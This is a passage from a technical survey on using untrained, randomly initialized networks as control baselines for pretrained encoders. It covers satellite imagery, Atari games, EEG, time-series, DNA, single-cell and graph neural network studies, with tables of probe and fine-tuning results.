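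The researchers point out that SAT-6 is too easy to separate the methods. They also found that enlarging EuroSAT's colour images from 64 to 224 pixels a side raised the untrained network's score from 59.9% to 73.8% and the ImageNet network's from 82.1% to 91.2%. A study that enlarged the images only for the trained network would report a gain from training of 31 points instead of 17.

Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2021), in *A generalizable and accessible approach to machine learning with global satellite imagery*, introduced MOSAIKS, which uses random features for practical mapping and works much like ROCKET does for time series. It cuts thousands of small patches at random from satellite images, uses each patch as a filter, applies a nonlinear step to the filter's responses, and averages them over the image. Users then fit a ridge regression on these averages to predict whatever they want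 to map. The filters are only partly random because they come from real images.

Rolf and colleagues used the same 8,192 MOSAIKS features for seven tasks across the United States. *R*² was 0.91 for forest cover, 0.72 for population density and 0.45 for average income. A ResNet-18 trained separately for each task scored only 0.04 higher on average, and slightly lower on house prices. Features from a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet did far worse than the MOSAIKS features on all seven tasks.

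Combining the trained ResNet-18's features with the MOSAIKS features improved *R*² by at most 0.01 over the better of the two alone on most tasks. Rolf and colleagues suggest that both methods may be close to a ceiling, since satellite images do not show some things that affect house prices, such as school districts. A near-tie with MOSAIKS may therefore mean that the images contain little else that would improve the predictions.

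### Reading the state of Atari games

Video games allow a more detailed test because the correct answers are stored in the game's memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand and colleagues identified which bytes of memory hold the score, the positions of characters and other variables in 22 Atari games. They froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier for each variable to predict its value from the encoder's 256-number output for a single frame.

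The table gives F1 scores, which combine the rates of false alarms and misses and equal 1 for perfect predictions. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learned to reconstruct frames from a compressed code. ST-DIM, the method Anand's group proposed, learned to match parts of one frame with the next frame.

| Variable | Always the commonest value | Untrained | VAE | ST-DIM | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
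| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mean over games, all variables | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

ST-DIM's mean is 0.54 above that of the baseline that always predicts the most common value, and the untrained network's is 0.30 above it. Anand and colleagues attribute the untrained network's strong result to its convolutional structure. Displays are probably easy for the untrained network because they stay in one place on the screen, so each digit always affects the same inputs to the encoder's final layer.

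The benefit of training is clearest for small objects. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases a VAE's reconstruction error. ST-DIM compares small parts of the frame, which makes such details matter more. The VAE's mean score is below the untrained network's, and in Freeway it scored 0.01 compared with the untrained network's 0.50.

The gain from training also varies widely between games. In Pong, ST-DIM scored 0.81 and the untrained network 0.17, but in River Raid the scores were 0.36 and 0.34. A study that tested only one game could have found a large gain or almost none.

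### When the row can be left out

By 2020, a random-initialization row added little to an ImageNet table. Grill et al. compared BYOL with other self-supervised methods that scored between 60% and 73%, and reported the random network's 1.4% in the text rather than the table. Nobody doubted that the trained networks had learned something, and the row would not have changed their ranking. Omitting the row is reasonable when the photographs, architecture, layer and classifier are familiar and the only question is which training method works best.

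That reasoning does not carry over to new tasks. Grill and colleagues also tested BYOL on 12 other image collections, but their table includes a "Random init" row only among the fine-tuned networks. On photographs of cars, the randomly initialized network scored 91.4% after training from scratch, compared with 91.6% for fine-tuned BYOL. The table has no frozen random network to compare with BYOL's 67.8% in linear evaluation.

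BYOL's depth-estimation comparison also lacked an untrained encoder. Its features gave depths close to the true value for 84.6% of pixels in indoor scenes, compared with 81.1% for features trained with ImageNet labels. Goyal's group tested a related task, predicting which way each visible surface faces, and included a network trained entirely from scratch. That network had an average error of 26.3 degrees, compared with 26.4 for frozen ImageNet features with a trained final part and 22.4 for the best self-supervised features. Pretraining with ImageNet labels thus gave no advantage here, and readers could not have learned this from a table of pretrained networks alone.

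Probes that track objects or predict physical motion in video also need an untrained encoder as a control. The Atari results show that random convolutional features can reveal the positions of many objects in a single frame, so a good position score is weak evidence that a video encoder learned to track objects. Speed may be a better test if the input is a single frame, but an untrained encoder that receives several frames could still preserve information about motion.

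Recent work on satellite images still uses random features. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which describes a model for mapping the whole planet from few labels, uses a version of MOSAIKS with purely random filters as one of its baselines. The researchers tried between 64 and 8,192 features and tuned the baseline on the evaluation data, which favours the baseline and makes any gain the model still shows over it more convincing. *Mapping on a Budget* (2025) uses MOSAIKS as its main method to study where to collect labels, because refitting a linear model takes little enough compute to repeat under many conditions.

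A newer kind of benchmark tests encoders on faulty images. *RSPDBench* (2026) freezes satellite-image encoders, fits classifiers on clean images and tests them on degraded ones. A drop in score could mean that the encoder is fragile or that the fault removed the information needed to classify the image. Running an untrained encoder through the same test would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if it scores well above chance on clean images.

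## Pretrained models for time series, EEG and biology against untrained copies

Researchers have applied the approach behind language models to sensor readings, brain recordings, DNA and gene activity in single cells. They pretrain a large network, called a foundation model, on unlabelled data and release its weights for use on many tasks. Several groups have compared these models with copies that have random weights. Pretraining helped more often than not, but usually by only a few points, and simple methods designed for each type of data often beat both the pretrained and random-weight networks.

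### Good features and good starting points

A pretrained model can be useful for its frozen features or as a starting point for fine-tuning. The training gain measures how much pretraining improved the frozen features. To measure how good a starting point the pretrained weights are, researchers compare them with a from-scratch baseline, and the difference is the fine-tuning gain:

fine-tuning gain = *S*(pretrained, then fine-tuned) − *S*(random, then trained on the task)

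The two gains can differ greatly for the same model and data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured both for models of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The table shows two of the results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of two classes. The frozen scores come from each network's best layer.

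| Model and task | Untrained, frozen | Pretrained, frozen | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, imagined movements | 0.514 | 0.545 | 0.611 | 0.848 |
| LUNA, Alzheimer's disease | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.935 | 0.663 |

CBraMod's frozen features were almost useless for telling imagined movements apart, but fine-tuning worked much better from its pretrained weights than from random ones. LUNA's frozen features separated Alzheimer's patients from other people almost perfectly, but fine-tuning made them much worse. Jeon and colleagues had used a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) for the pretrained network than for the random one, so they repeated the LUNA experiment with three rates shared by both networks. The pretrained network still scored 0.12 to 0.29 lower. The Alzheimer's test recordings come from only four people, so the results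 might differ for other patients.

Fine-tuning can change every weight, so a good starting point is one from which training easily reaches good features. A probe may not be able to read the answer from the network before fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' experiment with rescaled random weights showed that the starting point need not contain any knowledge of the data.

### Time series

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested only frozen features. They ran seven released models from four families on the UEA archive, a standard collection of 30 classification datasets in which each example has several channels, such as the axes of a motion sensor. The models mostly process each channel separately and combine the resulting vectors.

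For each model, the researchers made five untrained copies with different seeds. They fitted two linear and two nonlinear classifiers on the vectors from the pretrained model and each copy, then averaged accuracy over the classifiers. For the untrained copies, they also averaged over the seeds. Some runs could not be completed, which left 26 or 27 datasets per model and 183 pairs of scores in all.

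| Model | Untrained | Pretrained | Mean gain in points (95% interval) | Datasets where pretraining won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | 68.0% | 70.3% | 2.3 (−1.2 to 5.5) | 21 of 26 |
| MOMENT-Base | 68.4% | 69.8% | 1.4 (−2.0 to 4.7) | 17 of 26 |
| MOMENT-Large | 68.4% | 70.2% | 1.8 (−1.7 to 4.8) | 16 of 26 |
| Mantis | 70.2% | 72.8% | 2.6 (−0.3 to 5.5) | 18 of 26 |
| MantisV2 | 69.5% | 72.1% | 2.6 (0.2 to 5.1) | 16 of 26 |
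| UniTS | 62.8% | 65.1% | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.8) | 18 of 27 |
| NuTime | 57.4% | 62.6% | 5.2 (2.8 to 7.9) | 21 of 26 |

Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.58 points on average over all 183 pairs, with 127 wins, 3 ties and 53 losses. Only NuTime's gain remained statistically significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for multiple tests. A single test on all the pairs gave *p* < 0.001, but the pairs are not independent because the same datasets recur for every model.

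Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim warn that the six non-significant results do not show that pretrained and untrained features are equivalent. The interval for MOMENT-Base runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 4.7, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a benefit almost as large as NuTime's.

The effect of pretraining varied widely between datasets. It raised MOMENT-Small's accuracy by about 20 points on two datasets and lowered it by about 20 on two others. On nine datasets, the untrained copies scored above 90%, with a mean of 95.1%, and pretraining added 2.1 of a possible 4.9 points. On the other 17, it added 2.4 of a possible 46 or so. The small average gain is therefore not just a result of easy datasets.

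The choice of classifier changed which models seemed to benefit most from pretraining. MOMENT-Large gained 2.6 points with linear classifiers and 0.9 with nonlinear ones, while Mantis gained 1.2 and 4.0, so a study with only one type of classifier could have ranked either model higher. Averaged over the seven models, the gain was 2.3 points with linear classifiers and 2.8 with nonlinear ones, so the linear classifiers did not substantially understate the average benefit.

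ROCKET, which uses random filters, had an average score of 75.4% on the 24 datasets that every method completed, higher than any of the pretrained models. Two other methods without pretraining, Hydra and Quant, scored 75.2%. The best foundation model, Mantis, scored 73.1%, and the worst, UniTS, scored 65.0%. Mantis was the best or joint best method on six datasets. The comparison is uneven because the foundation models' scores are averages over four classifiers, some of which may suit them badly, while ROCKET, Hydra and Quant used their own classifiers.

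### EEG

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim cite an earlier finding that Mantis classified EEG recordings about equally well with pretrained and random weights. Mantis is a general time-series model, so pretraining on EEG itself might help more. Jeon and colleagues tested this with five public EEG models and one of their own. They fitted linear probes on each layer of the frozen networks, used separate validation data to choose the layer, and averaged the results over three seeds.

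They also ran band power, a much simpler method that doesn't use a neural network. It measures the signal's strength in five frequency ranges at each electrode and passes these numbers to the same kind of probe. Each cell in the table gives the pretrained score and then the untrained one, both multiplied by 100. P300 is a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something they were watching for.

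| | P300 | Sleep stage | Emotion | Imagined movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 20 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Band power | 59 | 51–52 | 18–19 | 51–52 |
| CBraMod | 76.8 / 70.3 | 59.6 / 46.1 | 16.5 / 13.9 | 34.4 / 28.8 |
| LaBraM | 74.2 / 68.4 | 52.7 / 47.9 | 16.8 / 13.6 | 35.4 / 30.1 |
| EEGPT | 58.8 / 64.1 | 55.2 / 58.4 | 15.1 / 15.4 | 27.8 / 37.9 |
| LUNA | 61.5 / 56.8 | 56.8 / 59.3 | 16.5 / 17.4 | 31.6 / 34.4 |
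| LuMamba | 62.8 / 58.1 | 56.5 / 60.1 | 16.2 / 16.7 | not run |
| Jeon and colleagues' own | 79.5 / 76.3 | 36.6 / 36.0 | 14.7 / 14.2 | 37.0 / 36.5 |

The untrained copies matched or beat three of the six models, EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba, on both sleep and emotion. Pretraining helped CBraMod and LaBraM on all four tasks but hurt EEGPT on all four, so the result depends heavily on the model.

One possible reason is that Jeon and colleagues put all the recordings through one processing pipeline, which only partly matched each model's pretraining data. LUNA, for instance, was pretrained on voltage differences between pairs of electrodes. Unfamiliar input can make pretrained weights less effective because they are adapted to another format, a problem that random weights don't have.

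The emotion gaps for EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba are all below 1 point, which is too small to interpret. Jeon and colleagues compared two random draws of each network on three other datasets, and the scores differed by 0.030 on average. For LaBraM on the Alzheimer's data, one draw scored 0.857 and the other 0.741, so the apparent benefit of pretraining would have changed by more than 11 points depending on which draw the researchers used.

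Band power beat every frozen network on emotion and imagined movement. A small network trained from scratch reached 55.2% on imagined movement, so the recordings contained the information, but the large encoders made it hard for a probe to use. On sleep, five of the models beat band power, but three of those five did worse than their untrained copies.

Jeon and colleagues also used an untrained copy to trace a pattern across layers to the architecture rather than to pretraining. In their own model, a probe for imagined movement scored 0.708 at an early layer and only 0.507 at the output. The untrained copy showed the same rise and fall, so the pattern is not evidence that pretraining built useful early features that later layers discarded. They also found that picking the best layer by its test score, instead of on validation data, inflated that layer's score by 0.034 on average.

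Fewer labels did not generally increase the training gain, unlike in Zhang and Bowman's language experiments. Jeon and colleagues cut the labels to 10% in 18 combinations of model and dataset, and the gain grew by more than 0.02 in only five. In three of those five, pretraining was still no better than random weights.

For fine-tuning, the group ran 30 combinations with five seeds each. The average fine-tuning gain was positive in 23 combinations, but it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds in only five. Only LUNA on Alzheimer's disease showed a loss beyond the same threshold. That threshold is demanding with so few seeds, so some of the other gains may be real.

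Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026), in *EEGDash Corpus*, report a more favourable result for another model, REVE. Their score adjusts accuracy for chance. If *A* is the average accuracy over *K* classes, the score is

(*A* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. On seven tasks, frozen REVE averaged 0.333 and an untrained copy 0.200.

| Task | Untrained, frozen | Pretrained, frozen | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, fine-tuned |
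|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure detection | 0.029 | 0.529 | 0.023 | 0.264 |
| Mental arithmetic | 0.111 | 0.295 | 0.116 | 0.323 |
| Clinical recordings at rest | 0.568 | 0.681 | 0.601 | 0.675 |
| Imagined speech | 0.029 | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| Imagined movement, BCIC-IV-2a | 0.150 | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.352 |
| Imagined movement, PhysioNet | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.328 | 0.436 |
| Emotion | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.183 |
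| Mean | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.205 | 0.325 |

More than half of the frozen gap comes from seizure detection, where the pretrained score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.249). Without that task, the averages are 0.300 and 0.229, a gap equivalent to less than 4 points of accuracy on a two-class task. On the emotion task, which uses recordings from the same collection as Jeon and colleagues' emotion task, pretraining made almost no difference to REVE's frozen features. REVE therefore does better than some of the models Jeon and colleagues tested, but the two studies' results differ less than the averages suggest.

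On imagined movement, pretraining helped REVE's frozen features only slightly and its fine-tuned performance much more, as it did for CBraMod. The fine-tuning gain may be overstated, because the benchmark applies one training schedule to every network, and Jeon and colleagues point out that sharing a learning rate tends to undertrain the random one. The random REVE scored 0.205 with all its weights trained, hardly above its 0.200 when frozen.

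Shahi and colleagues also repeated REVE's pretraining on 14,075 hours of public recordings, less than a quarter of the original 61,415 hours. The frozen score was almost unchanged at 0.331, but the fine-tuned score was 0.273 instead of 0.325. Part of that difference comes from the scoring procedure, since the original weights reached only 0.301 when the group fine-tuned them. The rest may be because the additional recordings made REVE a better starting point for fine-tuning without improving its frozen features.

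### DNA

Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization to Transfer*, compared seven DNA models with randomly initialized counterparts on 52 tasks. The paper also circulates under its preprint title, *Genomic Foundationless Models*. The preprint's abstract is harsher, stating that random models can match or surpass pretrained ones and that most current pretrained models are of minimal use. The later abstract describes modest improvements from pretraining that depend on the tokenizer, which cuts a sequence into units.

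Some DNA models read one base (A, C, G or T) at a time. Others read fixed-length blocks of bases, called k-mers, or variable-length fragments that are common in the training data. Vishniakov and colleagues found that single-base models often matched or beat larger pretrained models with longer units, and that the models with longer units seemed to benefit from pretraining.

Paper Notes' automated summary of *Tokenization to Transfer* reports fine-tuning gains for one group of tasks that involve predicting chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. The score is a correlation between predicted and true classes, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

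| Model | What it reads | Fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Caduceus | Single bases | 0.014 |
| HyenaDNA | Single bases | 0.031 |
| Mistral | Single bases | 0.148 |
| DNABERT-2 | Frequent fragments | 0.059 |
| GENA-LM | Frequent fragments | 0.121 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, 500 million weights | Fixed blocks | 0.111 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2, 50 million weights | Fixed blocks | 0.177 |

Caduceus had little to gain from pretraining. According to Paper Notes, it averaged about 0.62 on difficult histone and enhancer tasks when it started from random weights, more than some much larger pretrained models. Mistral does not fit the pattern, since it reads single bases and still gained 0.148. It may be harder to train from scratch because it has 580 million weights, compared with Caduceus's 8 million.

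The researchers also pretrained two versions of HyenaDNA that differed only in the tokenizer. The version with blocks of six bases scored 0.326 on average, while the single-base version did worse here, at 0.139. This gap shows that the tokenizer can matter a lot. Both versions were pretrained, so the experiment does not measure what pretraining added to either.

The fine-tuning method can also bias the comparison. LoRA, a popular shortcut, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions, which suits a pretrained network but leaves a random one mostly random. Paper Notes reports that full fine-tuning consistently did better than LoRA, and that LoRA underestimates random networks and so exaggerates the benefit of pretraining.

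With frozen features, five of the seven random models classified gene types better than their pretrained counterparts, but only after the researchers enlarged the random models' vectors. At 64 numbers per vector, the pretrained models did better. The wider random models are not exact controls, because longer vectors alone can raise a score, as Wieting and Kiela found.

Variants that doctors have linked to disease often change a single base. Vishniakov and colleagues also found that neither the models' vectors nor the probabilities they assigned to each variant reliably reflected these changes. According to Paper Notes, some models gave two sequences nearly parallel vectors even when half of their bases differed. Average scores on classification tasks would not reveal this failure.

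### Single cells

Single-cell models learn from measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. In *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT, contain information about a donor's age, which neither model received during pretraining. Probes sorted immune cells from blood into four groups by donor age. No donor's cells appeared in both the fitting and test sets, so the probes could not succeed by recognizing individuals.

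Kendiukhov then replaced all the weights with random ones. Geneformer's accuracy fell from 34.4% to 23.6%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. For scGPT's layer 9, accuracy was 27.6% with trained weights and 27.8% with random ones. The test used 700 cells from 424 donors and one random draw per model.

Geneformer's result is good evidence that pretraining made age easier to decode. The scGPT result is harder to interpret because the pretrained and untrained models tied, with both scores close to chance. Kendiukhov attributes the weak signal to the architecture and the input, but scores this close to chance provide little evidence about what scGPT learned, especially in its other layers.

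A simpler method did better than both models. Kendiukhov fitted the same type of probe to the 50 main components of each cell's gene activity. In a larger sample from the same donors' collection, this reached 38.4%, compared with 32.2% for Geneformer. The probe therefore couldn't read some information from untrained Geneformer that was easy to read from the input, and pretraining recovered only part of it. A large gain from training can partly reflect how badly the untrained network handles its input.

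The gain also doesn't show that Geneformer learned how cells age. Older and younger donors have different mixtures of immune cells, and a probe can predict age from the mixture. Kendiukhov found a set of inflammation-related features in Geneformer that raised the predicted age when strengthened. The effect was about a third as large once the mixture of cells was matched across age groups, so most of it had come from differences in the mixture.

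These tests all used frozen features. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* reports a fine-tuning test of scGPT on a different task, predicting how a cell's gene activity changes after researchers alter one or more genes. One version started from pretrained weights and the other from random ones, with ten separately trained models per dataset. Across three datasets, the average scores differed by 0.004 (*P* = 0.89). The high *P*-value alone would not establish equivalence, but the difference is also tiny. Pretraining seems not to have helped scGPT on this task, though the test did not examine what its frozen features contain.

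### Why the benefit varies

Specialists summarize EEG by its band power and gene activity by its main components, and these simple summaries already capture much of what the tasks require. A general encoder must preserve the same information before it can add to it, and in several of these studies the encoders did not.

The input format also affects how well the untrained copy does. EEG and other time series enter as measured values, and random layers tend to keep similar signals similar. DNA blocks and genes usually enter as tokens, whose vectors are random and unrelated before training. For example, two six-base sequences that differ only in the last base share five of their six vectors in a model that tokenizes single bases, but an untrained model that tokenizes blocks of six represents them as two unrelated vectors. The second model can learn which blocks behave alike during pretraining.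 This may explain the role of the tokenizer in DNA models, and why untrained Geneformer, which receives genes in order of their activity, performed no better than chance.

Pretraining also depends on the data being predictable. Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, trained the same BERT architecture on English text and on plant DNA, using 4,096 possible tokens and the same number of training tokens for both. If all 4,096 tokens were equally likely, the uncertainty would be 12 bits. When the text models predicted a hidden token, fewer than 2 bits of uncertainty remained on average, comparable to a choice among four equally likely tokens. For models that read DNA in blocks of six bases, more than 11 bits remained, comparable to a choice among over 2,000.

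Rochkoulets and colleagues also measured how sensitive the predictions were to different weights. In the text models, most of the sensitivity was to weights in the layers that relate tokens to one another. In the DNA models, it was to the vectors for individual tokens, which suggests that these models learned little about context. An untrained network's output also carries information about which tokens are present, so a pretrained model that adds little else would have only a small advantage over it. The researchers did not test this on downstream tasks, and their models were small.

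The benefit is clearer when pretraining closely resembles the final task. *ExoShorkie* describes a model that predicts how much RNA yeast produces from foreign DNA placed inside it. Its starting weights came from Shorkie, a model trained to predict RNA levels from yeast's own DNA. Models starting from these weights predicted better than the same architecture starting from random weights (*p* = 0.016). Much of the benefit may come from Shorkie's training on measured RNA levels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from unlabelled DNA.

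*Understanding Transfer Learning of RNA Foundation Models on Downstream Tasks* similarly reports that frozen features from pretrained RNA models did not transfer reliably across tasks. Pretraining helped when its objective matched the task, mainly by giving fine-tuning a better starting point.

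## Untrained graph neural networks and random node features

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations or atoms joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node from the node's own attributes and those of its neighbours. Networks with random weights often perform nearly as well as trained ones, because their architecture combines information from neighbours, which is useful on many graphs whatever the weights are.

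### Message passing

Most graph networks work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them, and passes the result through weights and a nonlinear function. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced a widely used version, the graph convolutional network (GCN):

*h*ᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*W* / √(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ) )

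Here *h*ⱼ is the current vector of node *j*, *h*ᵢ′ is the new vector of node *i*, *W* is the layer's weight matrix and σ is the nonlinear function. The sum runs over node *i* and its neighbours, and *d*ᵢ is the number of terms. Training changes only *W*, and the graph determines which nodes share information.

Suppose there are four papers, two on biology and two on physics. Each has one attribute, a noisy score that tends to be positive for biology. The biology papers cite each other, and so do the physics papers. Each sum has two terms, the paper's own score and its neighbour's, so a layer averages the two scores.

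| Paper | Subject | Own score | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Biology | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | Biology | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | Physics | −1 | −0.4 |
| D | Physics | 0.2 | −0.4 |

A threshold at zero classifies 2 of the 4 papers correctly from their own scores and all 4 after averaging, because averaging with their neighbours corrects the misleading scores of papers B and D. A probe can still separate the two groups after a random weight is applied. For example, if *W* is −0.7 and σ is a ReLU, the biology papers get 0 and the physics papers get 0.28.

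### When neighbours have different labels

Suppose instead that A and D cite each other, and so do B and C. Averaging gives A and D a value of 0.6, and B and C a value of −0.6. Linked papers now have identical values but different subjects, so every probe classifies exactly 2 of the 4 papers correctly. Training *W* cannot help, because the GCN formula applies the same weights to a node and its neighbour.

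Subtracting the neighbour's score separates the subjects, giving 0.8 for both biology papers and −0.8 for both physics papers. A layer with separate weights for a node and its neighbours can learn this subtraction. If those two weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, a single unit separates the subjects about 37% of the time. A wide random layer would therefore contain many useful units, but a probe would need labels to find them. Training should matter more on graphs like this than on graphs where neighbours agree, provided the architecture allows the subtraction.

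### Untrained networks on citation and social graphs

In an early demonstration, Kipf and Welling applied a three-layer GCN with random weights to the karate club graph, which records ties between the 34 members of a club. They trained neither the network nor a classifier on its outputs. Each member's only input feature was a marker of identity, so the links were the only information about how members were related. They plotted the network's two-dimensional outputs and found them comparable to those of DeepWalk, a method that requires training.

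This was one representative plot, without a score. It was also a favourable case, because the four groups came from an algorithm that looks for densely linked sets of nodes and so mostly puts neighbours in the same group.

*Deep Graph Infomax* (2018) reports scores on larger graphs. The method trains an encoder without labels to distinguish the real graph from a corrupted one, such as one with the attributes shuffled among the nodes. The "Random-Init" row is the baseline, an encoder with random weights where only a logistic regression on its output is trained. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation graphs, and the task is to predict a paper's topic from its words and links. The task for Reddit is to predict which community a post belongs to, and for PPI, the roles of proteins. The last two rows are F1 scores.

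| Dataset | Attributes alone | Untrained encoder | Trained without labels | Best listed network trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.9% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 81.5% |
| Citeseer | 49.3% | 61.9% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| Pubmed | 69.1% | 69.6% | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Reddit | 0.585 | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.958 |
| PPI | 0.422 | 0.626 | 0.638 | 0.969 |

On Cora, the untrained encoder adds 21 points over the words alone, and training adds another 13. On Reddit, nearly all of the improvement comes from the untrained encoder. Training also adds very little on PPI, but for a different reason. Networks trained with labels reach 0.969 there, so training without labels missed much of what could be learned.

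The untrained encoder also beat four versions of GraphSAGE, an earlier method trained without labels. Their best scores were 0.908 on Reddit and 0.502 on PPI. *Deep Graph Infomax* suggests that GraphSAGE's training objective may have been ineffective on these tasks. That is plausible, but the untrained encoder also had a different architecture from GraphSAGE, which could explain part of its advantage.

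Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Train It*, offer a theoretical reason to expect small gaps. They remove the nonlinear functions, which often costs graph networks little accuracy. A network with *L* layers then computes *A*ᴸ*XM*, where *X* holds the attributes, *A* combines neighbours and *M* is the product of all the weight matrices. Let *M*\* be the trained product and *V*\* the trained output layer. If the random product *M* has an inverse, one can choose the output layer *V* = *M*⁻¹*M*\**V*\*, and then

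*A*ᴸ*XMV* = *A*ᴸ*XM*\**V*\*

So some output layer on top of the random weights reproduces the trained network exactly. But a few labels may not be enough to find it, and Cora has only 20 labelled papers per topic. The Cora encoder also compresses 1,433 word features into 512 numbers, so its weight matrix has no inverse. Both facts may contribute to the 13-point gap.

### How the random weights mix the features

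Bui, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks*, matched trained networks while keeping the message-passing layers random. They first train an embedding layer, which processes each node's attributes, on the task, then freeze it and train a classifier on the network's output. Each message-passing layer between them multiplies every number in a node's vector by a separate random factor between 0 and 1, without mixing the numbers. The factors change every time the network runs.

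| Message-passing weights | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the rest of the network | 81.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% |
| Random factors, redrawn on every run | 82.4% | 70.8% | 78.9% |
| Random factors, drawn once | 81.3% | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Full random matrices, drawn once | 58.7% | 55.9% | 71.5% |

Full random matrices do much worse. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the entries all lying between 0 and 1, which makes every output close to half the sum of the inputs and therefore nearly the same as the others. The more usual weights, centred on zero, would not have this problem.

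Most of the benefit comes from combining information from neighbouring nodes, and the random factors add little. On Citeseer, the pretrained embedding scored 54.4% without message passing. Adding message-passing layers that leave the numbers unscaled raised this to 69.3%, and adding the random factors raised it to 70.8%.

The group also replaced the trained embedding layer with a random one and trained only the classifier. This version scored 82.8% on Cora. Untrained graph encoders have scored 58.7%, 69.3% and 82.8% on this dataset, depending on how they mix the features. The fully trained network scored 81.5%, so the choice of untrained encoder could make training appear to add 23 points or nothing.

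Bui and colleagues report that their method trains up to 6 times faster and uses up to 3 times less memory, both measured with a 32-layer network on Pubmed. With 8 layers, it trained 3 times faster. On a graph of 2.4 million products, it trained about 1.6 times faster and reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for full training. These speed-ups are based on time per pass through the data, so they exclude the time spent pretraining the embedding layer.

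### The Weisfeiler–Leman limit

Message passing cannot distinguish some graphs, and the Weisfeiler–Leman test, published in 1968, identifies which ones. The test starts by giving every node the same colour. In each round, it recolours each node based on the colours of its neighbours, and it ends when the colours stop dividing the nodes further. If two graphs end up with different counts of colours, they are different graphs.

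Two separate triangles and one hexagon both have six nodes, each with two neighbours. In the Weisfeiler-Leman test, all nodes start with the same colour. Every node in these graphs then has two neighbours of the same colour, so all the nodes get the same new colour in every round, and the test cannot distinguish the graphs. A message-passing network without node attributes cannot distinguish them either, because every node adds up two identical vectors in every layer, which makes the outputs for the two graphs identical whatever the weights are. If trained and untrained networks tie on telling such graphs apart, the tie reflects the architecture and gives no information about the training.

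Böker, Levie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, extended the test from a yes-or-no answer to a distance between graphs. They proved that two graphs are close in this distance if and only if all message-passing networks, up to a certain depth and sensitivity to their inputs, give them similar vectors. The outputs of many different networks therefore jointly preserve the similarities between graphs, much as random projections preserve distances between vectors, and a wide random network acts roughly like many small ones side by side.

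The theorem covers all possible networks, so it doesn't guarantee that a finite random sample is enough. Böker and colleagues tested this on six collections of graphs, covering molecules, proteins, film collaborations and online discussions. They froze the input and hidden layers of two architectures, GIN and GraphConv, at random weights and trained only the output layers. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten splits of the data.

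| Dataset | GIN, untrained | GIN, trained | GraphConv, untrained | GraphConv, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 82.6% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 81.6% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 70.7% | 70.0% | 65.8% | 59.1% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 47.6% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 38.8% |
| NCI1 | 77.8% | 78.6% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| PROTEINS | 73.5% | 73.5% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 82.3% | 89.7% | 77.2% | 82.4% |

Averaged over the six datasets, training gained 0.4 points for GIN and lost 0.3 for GraphConv. It clearly helped on REDDIT-BINARY, by 7 points for GIN and 5 for GraphConv. On the film datasets it lowered the scores, which suggests that training went badly there, since a trained network could have done as well by keeping its initial hidden weights. The group also picked a way of combining neighbours that matched the theory, and another might have suited training better.

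The untrained networks had 512 units per layer, and accuracy fell with fewer units. Adding layers raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Freezing the hidden layers cut training time by 20% to 46%.

### Random node features

Random node features are random numbers that a network receives as node attributes. They are distinct from random weights, and a network that uses them may be fully trained. Researchers use them in two ways.

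This control replaces the real node attributes with noise. If a network scores as well on noise as on the real attributes, its result comes from the links. This could happen on Cora, where DeepWalk reaches 67.2% from the links alone and the words alone give 47.9%. On Reddit, the links alone give only 0.324 and the attributes alone give 0.585, so noise should lower the score much more.

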